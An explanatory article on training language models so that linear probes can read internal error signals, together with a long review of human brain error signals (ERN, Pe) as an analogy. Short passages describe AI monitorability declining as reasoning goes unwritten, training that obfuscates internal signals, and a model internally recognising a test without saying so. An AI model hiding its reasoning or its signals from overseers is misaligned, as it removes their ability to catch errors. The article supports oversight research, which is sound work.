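# Training Language Models to Carry Internal Error Signals That Overseers Can Read

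## What an internal error signal is and how one is read

An internal error signal is a pattern in a system's internal activity that predicts or marks the system's own error, whether or not its behaviour gives any sign of the error. Neuroscientists have recorded such signals in human brains for decades. Machine-learning researchers look for comparable patterns in language models, which often make false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Some have begun to fine-tune models (train them further on new examples) to create or strengthen a signal. They want a signal that a human or automatic overseer can act on when the text gives no warning.

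Suppose a user asks a model for court rulings on a point of law. The model answers in several fluent paragraphs, one of which cites a ruling that no court ever gave, in a sentence that reads just like those around it. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity as the model writes, and gives the invented case name a 0.9 probability of being false and the genuine names nearby about 0.1. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents classifiers of this kind. In one legal answer, one of them flagged the phrase "at his residence in San Diego", which the model had made up.

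The invented ruling is a confabulation, a fluent false statement made without intent to deceive. Most machine-learning papers call it a hallucination. Deliberate deception is a separate problem, although some of the same tools apply to it.

Overseers have a particular reason to want such readings now. They usually monitor an AI agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, by having a second model review its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warns that several of the properties this review depends on are weakening. The technical paper behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.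 In one measurement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models in the same tests got no further than 6-minute problems.

The developers report the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI on "a substantial decrease" in how well Astra can be monitored through its written reasoning. It also quotes Google DeepMind reporting a similar decrease for Gemini 4 Argon, though DeepMind adds that Argon's reasoning is still legible and informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic concludes that tools for directly inspecting a model's internal activity have become more urgent because more of the model's thinking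 now happens outside its written reasoning.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists plain mistakes first among the things an overseer may need to detect, although most of this worry is about agents that misbehave. Losing written reasoning makes mistakes harder to detect too. A wrong step in the middle of 40 minutes' worth of unwritten working leaves no text to check. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew on 25 interviews with experts, noted that developers already probe models' internal activity. It also warned that future systems may lack the human-interpretable representations that today's systems have.

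### From hidden state to score

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers called the hidden state (many papers say "activation"). Each layer updates this list using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last layer's list to assign a probability to every possible next token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state. Hidden states contain much information about what the model is computing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them.

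A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read one property from hidden states. For a linear probe the whole calculation is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from statements they have already checked, label the false ones 1 and the true ones 0, and adjust w and b until p comes out close to the labels. The model itself does not change. Running the probe costs next to nothing, since the model computes its hidden states anyway, and the score arrives token by token along with the text.

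w is a direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies. A linear probe therefore works only if the hidden states for true and false statements differ along a single direction. It may fail even though the information is present, because the information is in a form it cannot use. It may also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies error. Even a pattern that tracks error perfectly may have no effect on which words the model produces.

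Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read hidden states another way. They train one model to describe a hidden state in ordinary language and a second model to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Their method needs no labels, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 it found cases where the model's hidden states represented a situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. A probe is simpler for spotting errors because it returns a number, and an overseer can set a threshold for that number.

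To train a signal into a model, rather than read one that is already there, researchers add the probe's prediction error to the model's training objective. This added term, called an auxiliary probe loss, changes the model so that the property becomes readable. Researchers often use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. A weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which at a width of 16 hold about 262,000 numbers in total.

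The trouble is that the same adjustment can alter what the model writes. A KL penalty guards against this. At each token it compares the fine-tuned model's output probabilities with the original model's and adds a cost that is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. In the form that Obeso and colleagues give it, the objective is

L = (1 − λ)·L_probe + λ·L_KL

with λ, between 0 and 1, setting the balance. If λ is too small, the signal may look better only because the model has started to write differently and make other mistakes. If it is too large, the hidden states can hardly move at all.

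### Slips, guesses and false beliefs

How much a probe can find depends on how the error came about.

In a slip, the system holds the right answer but produces a wrong one, like a typist who knows the spelling and hits the neighbouring key. A model that gets one digit wrong in a multiplication it does correctly on other attempts has probably slipped. Slips are the most promising case for an internal signal, because the system contains the correct answer, or the means to reach it, and this can conflict with its output. They can be hard to recognise from outside. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. The model may have had the spelling available and failed to use it, which would be a slip, or it may never have had the letters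 in a form it could count.

A guess is an answer produced without the knowledge to support it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They blame the way developers grade models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance, and training models to do well on such tests rewards guessing. The problem is worst for rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their theory predicts that after its first round of training, a model will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

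On this account, errors arise where a model cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones. The model could still carry an internal signal that it is guessing, because detecting a guess is easier than finding the right answer. The model would have to pick the right date out of 365, while a probe only has to detect that no date has any support.

The probe is then detecting ignorance, which predicts error only to the extent that guesses are wrong. A blind guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, but a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. If a model knows the answers to half of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses at the rest, a quarter of its answers will be wrong. Even if a probe flagged every guess and nothing else, half of the answers it flagged would be correct.

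A firmly held false belief is even harder to detect. If the training text repeats a falsehood often enough, the model will give it with high probability, in any wording, on every attempt. Kalai and colleagues consider it inevitable that a large body of training text contains errors and half-truths. The model may retrieve a learned falsehood by the same process as a learned fact, in which case its hidden states contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

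Training may not be able to make a model signal errors it firmly believes. Researchers could label a claim as false and train the model to mark it, but the mark would then come from the labeller's knowledge, and they might as well correct the belief. For false beliefs that nobody has labelled, a signal would have to rely on indirect clues, such as whether popular myths are common on the subject. A possible exception is a model that holds both a falsehood and evidence against it. The conflict might be readable, though such an error is already close to a slip. Where no conflict exists, firmly held errors limit what any detector of this kind can catch, however well its designers train it.

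In practice, a model's guesses are hard to tell apart from its beliefs. Repeated sampling helps a little, because guesses tend to vary more between samples than beliefs do, but a model can also make the same unfounded guess every time.

### Tests for a candidate signal

A probe can do well in an experiment for reasons that make it useless elsewhere. These are the questions to put to any candidate:

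1. Does it predict error? The score should run higher for wrong answers than for right ones on examples that played no part in the probe's training.
2. Does it add to what the output already shows? An overseer can often look at the probabilities the model gave to its own words, ask the model to check itself, or sample several answers and measure how far their meanings spread (semantic entropy). A signal that only repeats this information is at best a cheaper way to get it.
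3. Does it hold across tasks? A probe that learned from invented names should have something useful to report about faulty arithmetic or a bug in a program.
4. Does it track error rather than difficulty? Models fail more often on obscure people than on famous ones, so a probe that had merely learned to recognise obscurity would earn a respectable score. The stricter comparison holds the question fixed and sets the model's wrong attempts against its right attempts at that same question.
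5. Does it arrive before the error is complete? A warning on the first token of an invented name leaves time to stop or look something up. One that arrives after the last token can still label the mistake. Timing has limits, though: in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong, and until then there is no error to mark, only a risk of one.
6. Does it survive later training? Developers keep adjusting models after the first fine-tuning, and a direction that a probe reads today may have moved by the next version. A worse outcome is obfuscation, a change produced by training that leaves the bad behaviour in place but makes the internal signal of it unreadable.

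A dedicated signal is an internal error signal that works across tasks, tracks error rather than topic or difficulty, and adds information beyond what the output already reveals. This standard is much stricter than requiring only that a probe find something. A signal that meets it can still be too late or too fragile for an overseer to use.

### AUROC, recall and the base rate

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, which some papers call AUC. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct case, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The flawless detector of guesses on yes-or-no questions has an AUROC of 0.83, because it gives its top score to every error but also to the third of correct answers that were lucky guesses.

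AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no overseer would accept, so it can hide large differences between detectors. For example, a detector that ranks 60% of errors above every correct case and scores the other 40% no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.8. A second detector, whose scores for errors and for correct cases form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, can have the same AUROC. If both are set to flag 1% of correct cases, the first catches about 60% of errors and the second about 13%. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of errors caught when the detector wrongly flags a set share of correct cases, captures this difference.

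Recall also doesn't account for how common errors are, which affects what share of a monitor's alarms are correct. Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 named entities (people, places, dates, citations), 50 of which the model invented, and a monitor like the one Obeso and colleagues built has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate (round numbers chosen for this example). The monitor catches 35 of the 50 invented entities but also flags 95 of the 950 real ones, so only 35 of its 130 alarms, or about 27%, are correct.

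The general rule, with r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and e for the share of entities that are errors, is

share of alarms that are right = r·e / (r·e + f·(1 − e))

and the result swings widely with e. If the model had invented 200 of the 1,000, the same monitor would be right in 64% of its alarms. If it had invented only 5, the figure would fall to about 3%. A more accurate model thus makes the same detector look worse, although its AUROC has not moved. Cutting false positives helps a great deal: with 50 inventions and 70% recall, a false-positive rate of 1% would make nearly four alarms in five correct.

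Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged names. An overseer who looks up each one does 130 searches instead of 1,000. Only 15 of the 870 unflagged names are invented, which is under 2%, compared with 5% of all 1,000 names. A system that deleted every flagged name would lose 95 genuine names to remove 35 invented ones.

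## Brain recordings: how error signals arise and whether they can be strengthened

When a person presses the wrong button in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a sharp negative voltage within about 100 milliseconds, before any feedback arrives. Most experiments on this signal, the error-related negativity (ERN), use the flanker task. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes a version in which participants see a short row of letters and press one button if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. The letters on either side, the flankers, match the middle one in some rows (HHH) and differ from it in others (SHS). Under modest time pressure, people can get more than a fifth of the mismatched rows wrong. They know the rule, so most of these errors are slips. *Error awareness and the insula* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) reports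 that healthy participants notice at least 90% of them.

The ERN is hard to see by eye on a single trial among the brain's other electrical activity. Researchers line up the recordings at the moment of the button press and average the errors separately from the correct responses, so that activity unrelated to the press largely cancels out. Two groups discovered the signal independently, according to Meyer and Hajcak's *A review examining the relationship between individual differences in the error-related negativity*. Falkenstein and colleagues published in 1991 and called it the error negativity, and Gehring and colleagues followed in 1993. Hajcak (2012), in *What We've Learned From Mistakes*, puts the peak at 50 milliseconds after the mistake, while Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, give a range of 50 to 100 milliseconds. A later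 positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), is more closely tied to noticing the error than the ERN is.

The voltage difference between errors and correct responses can be large. In *Classifying Response Correctness across Different Task Sets*, which tested 20 people, the voltage shortly after the button press was about 10 microvolts more negative for errors. The gap was wider in a flanker task than in a rotation task.

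The source of the ERN is harder to identify, because many arrangements of currents inside the head could produce the same voltages on the scalp. In 1994 researchers showed that a single source in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, would account for the pattern. Yeung and Summerfield cite stronger evidence from simultaneous EEG and brain scanning, in which the size of the ERN varied from trial to trial only with activity in the anterior cingulate. Drawing on later recordings from electrodes inside the brain, Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* that two neighbouring regions generate the ERN together: the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) and an area above it that includes the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA). Their voltages can add or cancel depending on how the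 cortex folds, and about 70% of people have an extra fold there.

### A clash between two responses

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2004 that the ERN reflects conflict between the response a person has just made and the one they should have made. In the row SHS, for example, the two S's start to activate the S response before the visual system has identified the middle letter. If that activation reaches the threshold for movement, the finger presses S. Evidence for the H keeps building up after the press, so for a short time the H and S responses are both strongly active, and the anterior cingulate detects this conflict.

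The measure of conflict is a product:

conflict = w · a_wrong · a_right

where the two a's are the activations of the wrong and right responses, and w is the strength with which each suppresses the other. The product is zero whenever only one response is active, however strongly. Setting w to 1 and choosing activations purely for illustration gives:

| Time from button press | Error (wrong × right) | Correct response (wrong × right) |
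|---|---|---|
| 100 ms before | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| At the press | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 50 ms after | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 150 ms after | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 |

On the error trial, conflict peaks after the press, when an ERN appears. On the correct trial, it peaks earlier and then fades, because further processing only confirms the response. This account is appealing because strong conflict after a response is enough to suggest an error, so the brain doesn't have to compare the response with a stored right answer.

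The account also predicts that when someone responds correctly to a contradictory row, a sign of conflict will appear before the response. Recordings support this. In *Twisting tongues to test for conflict-monitoring in speech production*, contradictory flankers produced a more negative voltage than matching ones between 250 and 350 milliseconds after the row appeared (4.8 microvolts against 7.6). *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2018) describes a simulated network in which two incompatible responses, when active together, drive a model anterior cingulate, which then raises the threshold for acting until the conflict settles. The network reproduces several features of real recordings, so the mechanism can work, but a simulation is weak evidence that brains use it.

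### A prediction error that moves to the response

Holroyd and Coles offered a different explanation in 2002, based on reinforcement learning. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between how well things are going and how well the brain expected them to go. When things turn out worse than expected, dopamine dips, and on this account the ERN appears when the dip reaches the medial frontal cortex. The timing of the dip depends on what the person has learned:

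prediction error = reward received + new expectation − old expectation

Learning moves most of the error signal from the feedback to the response. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. A beginner who has no idea which button goes with which letter expects 0.5 both before and after the press, so when the feedback shows that the answer was wrong, the prediction error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A practised participant who gets 90% of trials right expects 0.9. When this person presses the wrong button, the expectation immediately drops to, say, 0.05. The prediction error is then 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85 at the press and only 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 at the feedback.

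Feedback that reveals a mistake also produces a negative voltage, and its distribution over the scalp overlaps with that of the ERN. Klein and colleagues describe a flanker experiment in which the two traded off as the account predicts. Feedback usually produced no further negativity, because participants already knew how they had done. When they had less information at the moment of responding, the ERN was smaller and a response to the feedback appeared. Klein and colleagues read this as evidence for an error building up piece by piece, which would explain the trade-off equally well.

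Recordings from macaques are less supportive of the reinforcement account. Fu and colleagues report that in the supplementary eye field, a frontal area involved in eye movements, the neurons that respond to errors are distinct from those that respond to gaining or losing a reward, and only the error neurons predict the size of the ERN. In the cingulate, however, many error neurons also respond when an expected reward fails to arrive. The review proposes recording dopamine neurons and frontal error neurons at the same time to see which fire first. An earlier response in the dopamine neurons would support Holroyd and Coles, but if the frontal neurons fire first, they are probably sending the error signal to the dopamine system.

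*Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following errors* found that the size of the ERN on a given trial was related to how attention shifted afterwards. Both theories predict this because both treat the ERN as a signal that drives adjustment, so the finding does not favor either one.

### Error codes in single neurons

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, which lets researchers record individual neurons. *Representations of action monitoring and cognitive control by single neurons* (Fu, 2019) reports recordings from 1,171 neurons in the dACC and pre-SMA of 29 patients. The patients did a Stroop task in which they saw colour words in coloured ink and pressed a button to report the ink colour. If "green" appeared in red letters, the correct button was red. They erred on about 7% of trials, and feedback came one second after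 each press.

Of the neurons recorded during enough errors to analyse, 34% in the dACC and 46% in the pre-SMA fired differently after errors than after correct responses. Most of these fired more after errors, though a substantial minority fired less. The signal appeared first in the pre-SMA, about 52 milliseconds after the press, and reached the dACC about 60 milliseconds later. It was strongest before the feedback, which did not trigger it again. The ERN recorded inside the brain was larger on trials where the neurons that fire more after errors were most active.

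Individual neurons detected errors poorly, with an average AUROC of about 0.6 even among neurons that had passed a test for responding to errors. Combining many neurons makes the signal useful. If 25 neurons, each with an AUROC of 0.61, varied independently and had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, adding up their evidence would give an AUROC of about 0.92. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the true gain would be smaller. A linear probe on a language model benefits in the same way from combining thousands of weakly informative numbers.

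Fu also used these neurons to test the conflict account. If an error signal is simply conflict that occurs late, the same neurons should respond to conflict early in a trial, when word and ink disagree, but as a group they did not. More than 80% of the error neurons in each region were not conflict neurons, and the overlap between the two kinds was no greater than chance. The account also implies that the ERN should be larger after errors on trials where word and ink agree, because both favour the right button and the late conflict should be unusually strong. Yet the ERN was about the same size whether word and ink agreed or disagreed. The brain evidently registers conflict, but these results make it unlikely that its error signal is just late conflict.

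Fu and colleagues favour a model in which the brain sends a copy of each motor command back to the frontal cortex, which compares it with the action that the goal called for. In this model, neurons that fire more after errors detect a mismatch, and those that fire less detect a match. Damage to the parts of the thalamus that could carry the copy abolishes the error-related negativity (ERN), whereas the ERN was largely normal in a patient who had lost bodily sensation. This suggests that the signal depends on the motor command and does not require feeling the finger move. Such a mechanism can catch an error only if the brain has the right action available for comparison. Klein and colleagues note that people often miss errors that come from misunderstanding the situation, and make them with high confidence.

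### One error code or many

An error signal would be much more useful to other parts of the brain if it had the same form in every task. Fu's group tested whether it does in 34 patients, using the Stroop task and a second task. In the second task, described in Caltech's *To Err Is Human*, patients saw three digits and pressed the button for the one that differed. In 311 the answer is 3, but its position and the two 1s both bias patients towards the wrong button. Errors therefore have different causes in the two tasks, but they produced similar patterns of activity across the population of neurons.

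The patterns also carried details of the task. *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022) describes how the same neurons can carry both a general error signal and these details. In a much simplified version with only two axes of activity, a Stroop error might shift activity by +1 on the first axis and +0.5 on the second, while an error in the digit task shifts it by +1 and −0.5. The shift on the first axis is the same for both errors, so it shows that an error has occurred, and the shift on the second shows which task it was. One brain area can therefore detect errors in general while another corrects a particular mistake, using the same neurons with different weights. Fu and colleagues' later review likewise finds that most human error neurons respond to errors across tasks, while the responses of the rest depend on the task.

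This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to find a dedicated error signal in a language model, but it comes from only two tasks. Both involve fast button presses and a tempting wrong answer, and in both the patient can see everything needed to respond correctly. We can't infer from them that the same code marks a false memory or a faulty argument.

Other studies point to more specialised monitoring. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes recordings from inside the brain during three conflict tasks. Researchers could decode conflict within each task, but the signal did not carry over to the others. That result concerns conflict, so it does not contradict the finding on errors. *Twisting tongues* compared the flanker task with reading tongue twisters aloud and found that the size of people's ERN in one task did not correlate with its size in the other. People might still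 use some of the same neurons for both tasks, since the strength of a shared signal could depend on how they approach each one. Even so, a person's ERN in one task is a poor guide to their error monitoring in general.

### Activity before the error

The error-related negativity (ERN) occurs after the response, so it can prompt a quick correction but cannot be used to predict the error it marks. Researchers have to look at other brain activity to predict errors.

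In 2008, Eichele and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, to scan people performing a flanker task. Brain activity began to drift about 30 seconds before an error. It rose in regions that normally quieten during a task and fell in regions that help to sustain effort. The pattern looks like a gradual loss of concentration, and Klein and colleagues cite the study as an example of errors that come from disengaging from a task.

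A drift that lasts 30 seconds spans many trials, most of which the person gets right, so it indicates a raised risk of error but not which response will be wrong. Fu and colleagues describe single neurons in the human medial frontal cortex that track how likely conflict is, based on recent trials. These neurons' activity predicts both the speed of the next response and the chance of an error, which makes it closer to an estimate of difficulty than to a detected mistake. An overseer could use such forecasts to decide when to watch more closely, but would still need another way to tell which answers were wrong.

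Mind wandering may also weaken the error signal that follows a mistake. *Single-Unit Activity in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe Reflects Reduced Error Monitoring* found error responses in neurons well away from the frontal cortex, and these responses were weaker when people's minds had wandered. If this holds generally, error monitoring is weaker in a state that also makes errors more likely.

### Making the signal larger

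Gehring and colleagues (1993) found that the ERN was larger when instructions stressed accuracy over speed. In *Punishment has a lasting impact on error-related brain activity*, Riesel, Weinberg and colleagues (2012) tested whether punishment would enlarge the ERN and whether the effect would last. They analysed data from 28 students doing a flanker task with arrows, which were blue in some blocks and yellow in others. For each student, errors in one colour could trigger a loud, high-pitched noise one second later, well after the ERN. The noise followed the first five errors in that colour and then half of the rest, averaging about 12 noises per person. It stopped for good halfway through the experiment.

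The noise depended only on whether the answer was wrong, and students got nothing for producing a larger ERN. The experiment therefore tests whether the signal grows when errors matter more, which is less direct than training the signal itself, as an auxiliary probe loss does in a language model. These were the average voltages, in microvolts:

| Phase and block colour | After errors | After correct responses | Gap |
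|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in use, unpunished colour | −0.13 | 7.66 | 7.79 |
| Noise in use, punished colour | −2.08 | 7.87 | 9.95 |
| Noise ended, unpunished colour | 0.34 | 7.63 | 7.29 |
| Noise ended, formerly punished colour | −1.59 | 7.69 | 9.28 |

Punishment made the voltage after errors about 1.9 microvolts more negative and left the voltage after correct responses almost unchanged, so the gap between them grew by more than a quarter. The change in the ERN was modest relative to the variation between people, at 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations. But it was mostly limited to errors, whereas general arousal might have shifted the voltage after every response. It is less clear whether punishment made individual errors easier to detect, because that also depends on how much the voltage varies from trial to trial.

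The effect barely faded after the noise stopped. By the last quarter of the experiment, every student knew this and had made many errors in the formerly punished colour without hearing the noise. A simple reinforcement account explains why punishment would enlarge the ERN, since a punished error is worse than an ordinary one. It less easily explains why the ERN stayed large after the punishment ended, unless the brain unlearns the value of an error very slowly.

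The larger signal did not come with fewer errors. While the noise was in use, students got 8.9% of trials wrong in the punished colour and 8.1% in the other, a difference well within chance. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the computer told students to speed up whenever their accuracy passed 90%, which would tend to raise their error rates again. Students slowed down by 19 milliseconds after errors in the punished colour and by 6 milliseconds after errors in the other, but this difference disappeared in the second half, while the larger ERN remained.

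Riesel, Kathmann and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment has a persistent effect on error-related brain activity*, repeated the experiment with 22 highly anxious people and 22 with low anxiety. In the anxious group, the ERN was larger for the punished colour, and it was still larger 24 hours later without further punishment. Punishment made no reliable difference in the low-anxiety group. The effect can therefore last, but this study did not confirm that it occurs in people generally. The paper also describes a 2017 experiment by Meyer and Gawlowska in which the ERN grew when people were punished for errors, but not when they were punished regardless of whether they made errors. This suggests that an unpleasant setting alone does not enlarge the ERN.

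Rewards can enlarge the ERN as well as punishments. Potts (2011), in *Impact of Reward and Punishment Motivation on Behavior Monitoring*, found a larger ERN on trials where participants were trying to avoid punishment, but Stürmer, Nigbur and colleagues (2011), in *Reward and punishment effects on error processing and conflict control*, also enlarged it by offering rewards. They suggest that a reward makes an error matter more. This would fit the conflict account as well as the reinforcement account, because a person who cares about the answer may attend more closely to the target, and the correct response would then be activated more strongly after an error.

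The role of anxiety remains unsettled. *Conditions affecting the association of general trait-anxiety with the ERN-Ne* found that more anxious people had a larger ERN when the experimenters induced worry and followed errors with screams. But *The case for compensatory processes* points to an experiment in which losing money for errors enlarged the ERN in people without anxiety but not in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose ERN tends to be large already. Their ERN may have had little room to grow, though that would not explain why Riesel's anxious participants responded the most. *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* found no link between trait anxiety and ERN size in a non-clinical sample. Riesel and colleagues cite estimates that genes may account for about half of the variation between people, so people's ERNs may differ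 considerably in size before any punishment.

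## Brain studies: when the signal, awareness and behaviour come apart

A larger ERN would be of limited use if people missed many of the errors that produce it, or noticed errors that do not produce it. To check, experimenters ask people after each response whether they got it right, then compare the electrical signal with the person's answer and with what the person does next. These three measures do not always agree.

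The error positivity (Pe) is a later signal that appears towards the back of the head about 200 to 500 milliseconds after an error. Klein and colleagues describe a common explanation in which people become aware of an error once enough evidence has built up from several sources, such as the feel of the movement, the sight of the result and changes in heart rate. On this account, the ERN reflects single pieces of evidence and the Pe reflects the running total.

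### Errors that people do not report

In an antisaccade task, a person watches the centre of a screen until a mark appears on one side, then has to look the opposite way. The reflex is to glance at the mark, often so briefly that the person doesn't notice. In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, 14 people looked the wrong way on 27.5% of trials and noticed about half of these errors. They corrected 93% of the unnoticed errors with a second eye movement, but only 64% of the noticed ones. People evidently don't need to be aware of an error to correct it, and a quick correction may make the error harder to notice.

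Nieuwenhuis and colleagues used this task in 2001 and found an ERN of the same size after noticed and unnoticed errors, while the Pe appeared only after noticed ones. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (Shalgi and Deouell, 2013) counts eleven studies that replicated the equal ERNs. One of them is *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness* (Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois, 2011), in which 14 students pressed a button when two faces matched and held back when the expressions differed. A Pe followed only the errors that the students signalled. The unnoticed errors came mainly from the faces that were hardest to tell apart, so the students may not have seen a difference.

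Six other studies found a larger ERN after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. Shalgi and Deouell suspect that researchers who found no difference had misclassified some errors as unnoticed, because people may not report an error they only half suspect. To separate these errors from truly unnoticed ones, Shalgi and Deouell asked people to judge whether each response was correct and then bet money on that judgement. When people made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the voltage was no more negative than after a confident correct response. After low bets, the voltage was intermediate, whether or not the response was correct.

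Misfiling could explain why "unnoticed" errors produce some ERN. But misfiling alone would make the two ERNs equal only if people had half noticed nearly all the errors they didn't report, so small samples probably contributed too. The betting method also has a weakness, because the errors people feel sure were correct may be the ones where they had least information about the right answer, which could shrink the ERN whether or not awareness matters. Kirschner and colleagues found a larger ERN for noticed errors, but the difference was borderline, reaching significance only when the analysis allowed for variations in trial timing. The difference in the Pe was clearer.

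Some errors that people do not report still produce an ERN, so an overseer who reads the signal could catch errors that one who relies on reports would miss. This holds whether or not people were conscious of the errors they did not report.

### Scanning 402 people

Brain-scan results had conflicted in a similar way. One group found no difference in anterior cingulate activity between noticed and unnoticed errors in samples of 13 and 16 people, but found one in a sample of 27 and in all three samples combined. *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study* (Dali, Brosnan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 402 people. Participants saw colour words and pressed a button when the word and its ink colour differed, but had to hold back when they matched. If they noticed a mistaken press, they pressed a different button on the next trial. They failed to hold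 back on 46% of the matching trials and signalled 86% of those errors.

Seventeen brain regions were more active for noticed errors than for unnoticed ones, including the anterior cingulate, the insula and the supplementary motor area. With so many participants, low statistical power is no longer a concern for the cingulate result. But the scanner took 2.46 seconds to capture each image, so it could not separate activity at the time of the ERN from activity at the time of the Pe. The cingulate activity also extended into the rostral (front) part, which some researchers consider a source of the Pe. The response method may also have added differences, since participants had to switch buttons only for noticed errors. The largest of the seventeen regions was in the left postcentral gyrus, which processes sensation from the right hand, and participants responded with that hand.

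Anterior cingulate activity predicted behaviour poorly. Its correlation was 0.09 with the share of errors a person noticed and −0.06 with how much the person slowed down after noticed errors, and neither differed reliably from zero. An area can therefore respond more strongly to noticed errors on average even if its activity barely predicts who notices more of them.

### Noticing an error without an ERN

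Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, used a flanker task to test whether people can notice an error when there is no ERN. Participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three buttons for the middle letter. The six flankers were identical and always belonged to a different button, and participants knew that pressing the flankers' button was always wrong. A meaningless pattern, the mask, covered the middle letter after 250 or 133 milliseconds. On a third of trials, the mask was there from the start and there was no middle letter, so the right answer was unknowable. Participants who pressed the flankers' button on these trials could work out that their response was wrong, but not which response would have been right.

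After each response, participants pressed a second key for "correct", "error" or "unsure". The voltages below are in microvolts, relative to correct responses. They come only from trials that participants judged appropriately, meaning errors they marked "error" and guesses they marked "unsure".

| Trial and response | Reported as an error | ERN difference | Pe difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter visible for 250 ms, wrong button | 89% | −1.75 | about 2.8 (both visible conditions) |
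| Letter visible for 133 ms, wrong button | 81% | −0.55 | about 2.8 (both visible conditions) |
| No letter, flankers' button | 82% | −0.08 | 2.43 |
| No letter, one of the other buttons | 3% | −0.07 | 1.54 |

With no middle letter, participants recognised most of their flanker responses as errors, and a clear Pe followed, but there was no ERN. The most convincing comparison is between the last two rows, where the displays were of the same kind. Participants reported errors in 82% of cases in one and 3% in the other, yet the voltages at the time of the ERN were almost identical.

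Other comparisons are less clear. Trials without a letter have no correct responses to serve as a baseline, so Dumsky and colleagues used correct responses from the 133-millisecond condition. When they used the 250-millisecond condition instead, they found a small but significant negative voltage of 0.55 microvolts. The test of whether the ERN and the Pe changed differently across the three conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). The main analysis also left out 12 of the 33 participants because they reported fewer than 40% of their flanker errors when there was no letter. These 12 noticed errors about as well as the others when the letter was visible, so they may have relied on knowing the right answer instead of applying the rule about flankers.

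The Pe in the last row was smaller than the Pe after a certain error. Two of the three buttons did not belong to the flankers, so a guess between them had a 50% chance of being wrong. The Pe might therefore work like a graded estimate of the chance of error, as a probe's score is meant to. But the smaller Pe could also be an average over guesses that people took for errors, each with a full Pe, and guesses that produced none. Dumsky and colleagues could not rule this out.

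### Errors that come from poor information

Showing the letter for 133 milliseconds instead of 250 cut the ERN by about two thirds, although people still reported 81% of their errors and the Pe did not reliably change. Scheffers and Coles had found a related effect in 2000 with hard-to-see letters. The ERN was larger the more wrong people judged their response to be, and smaller when the display gave them little information.

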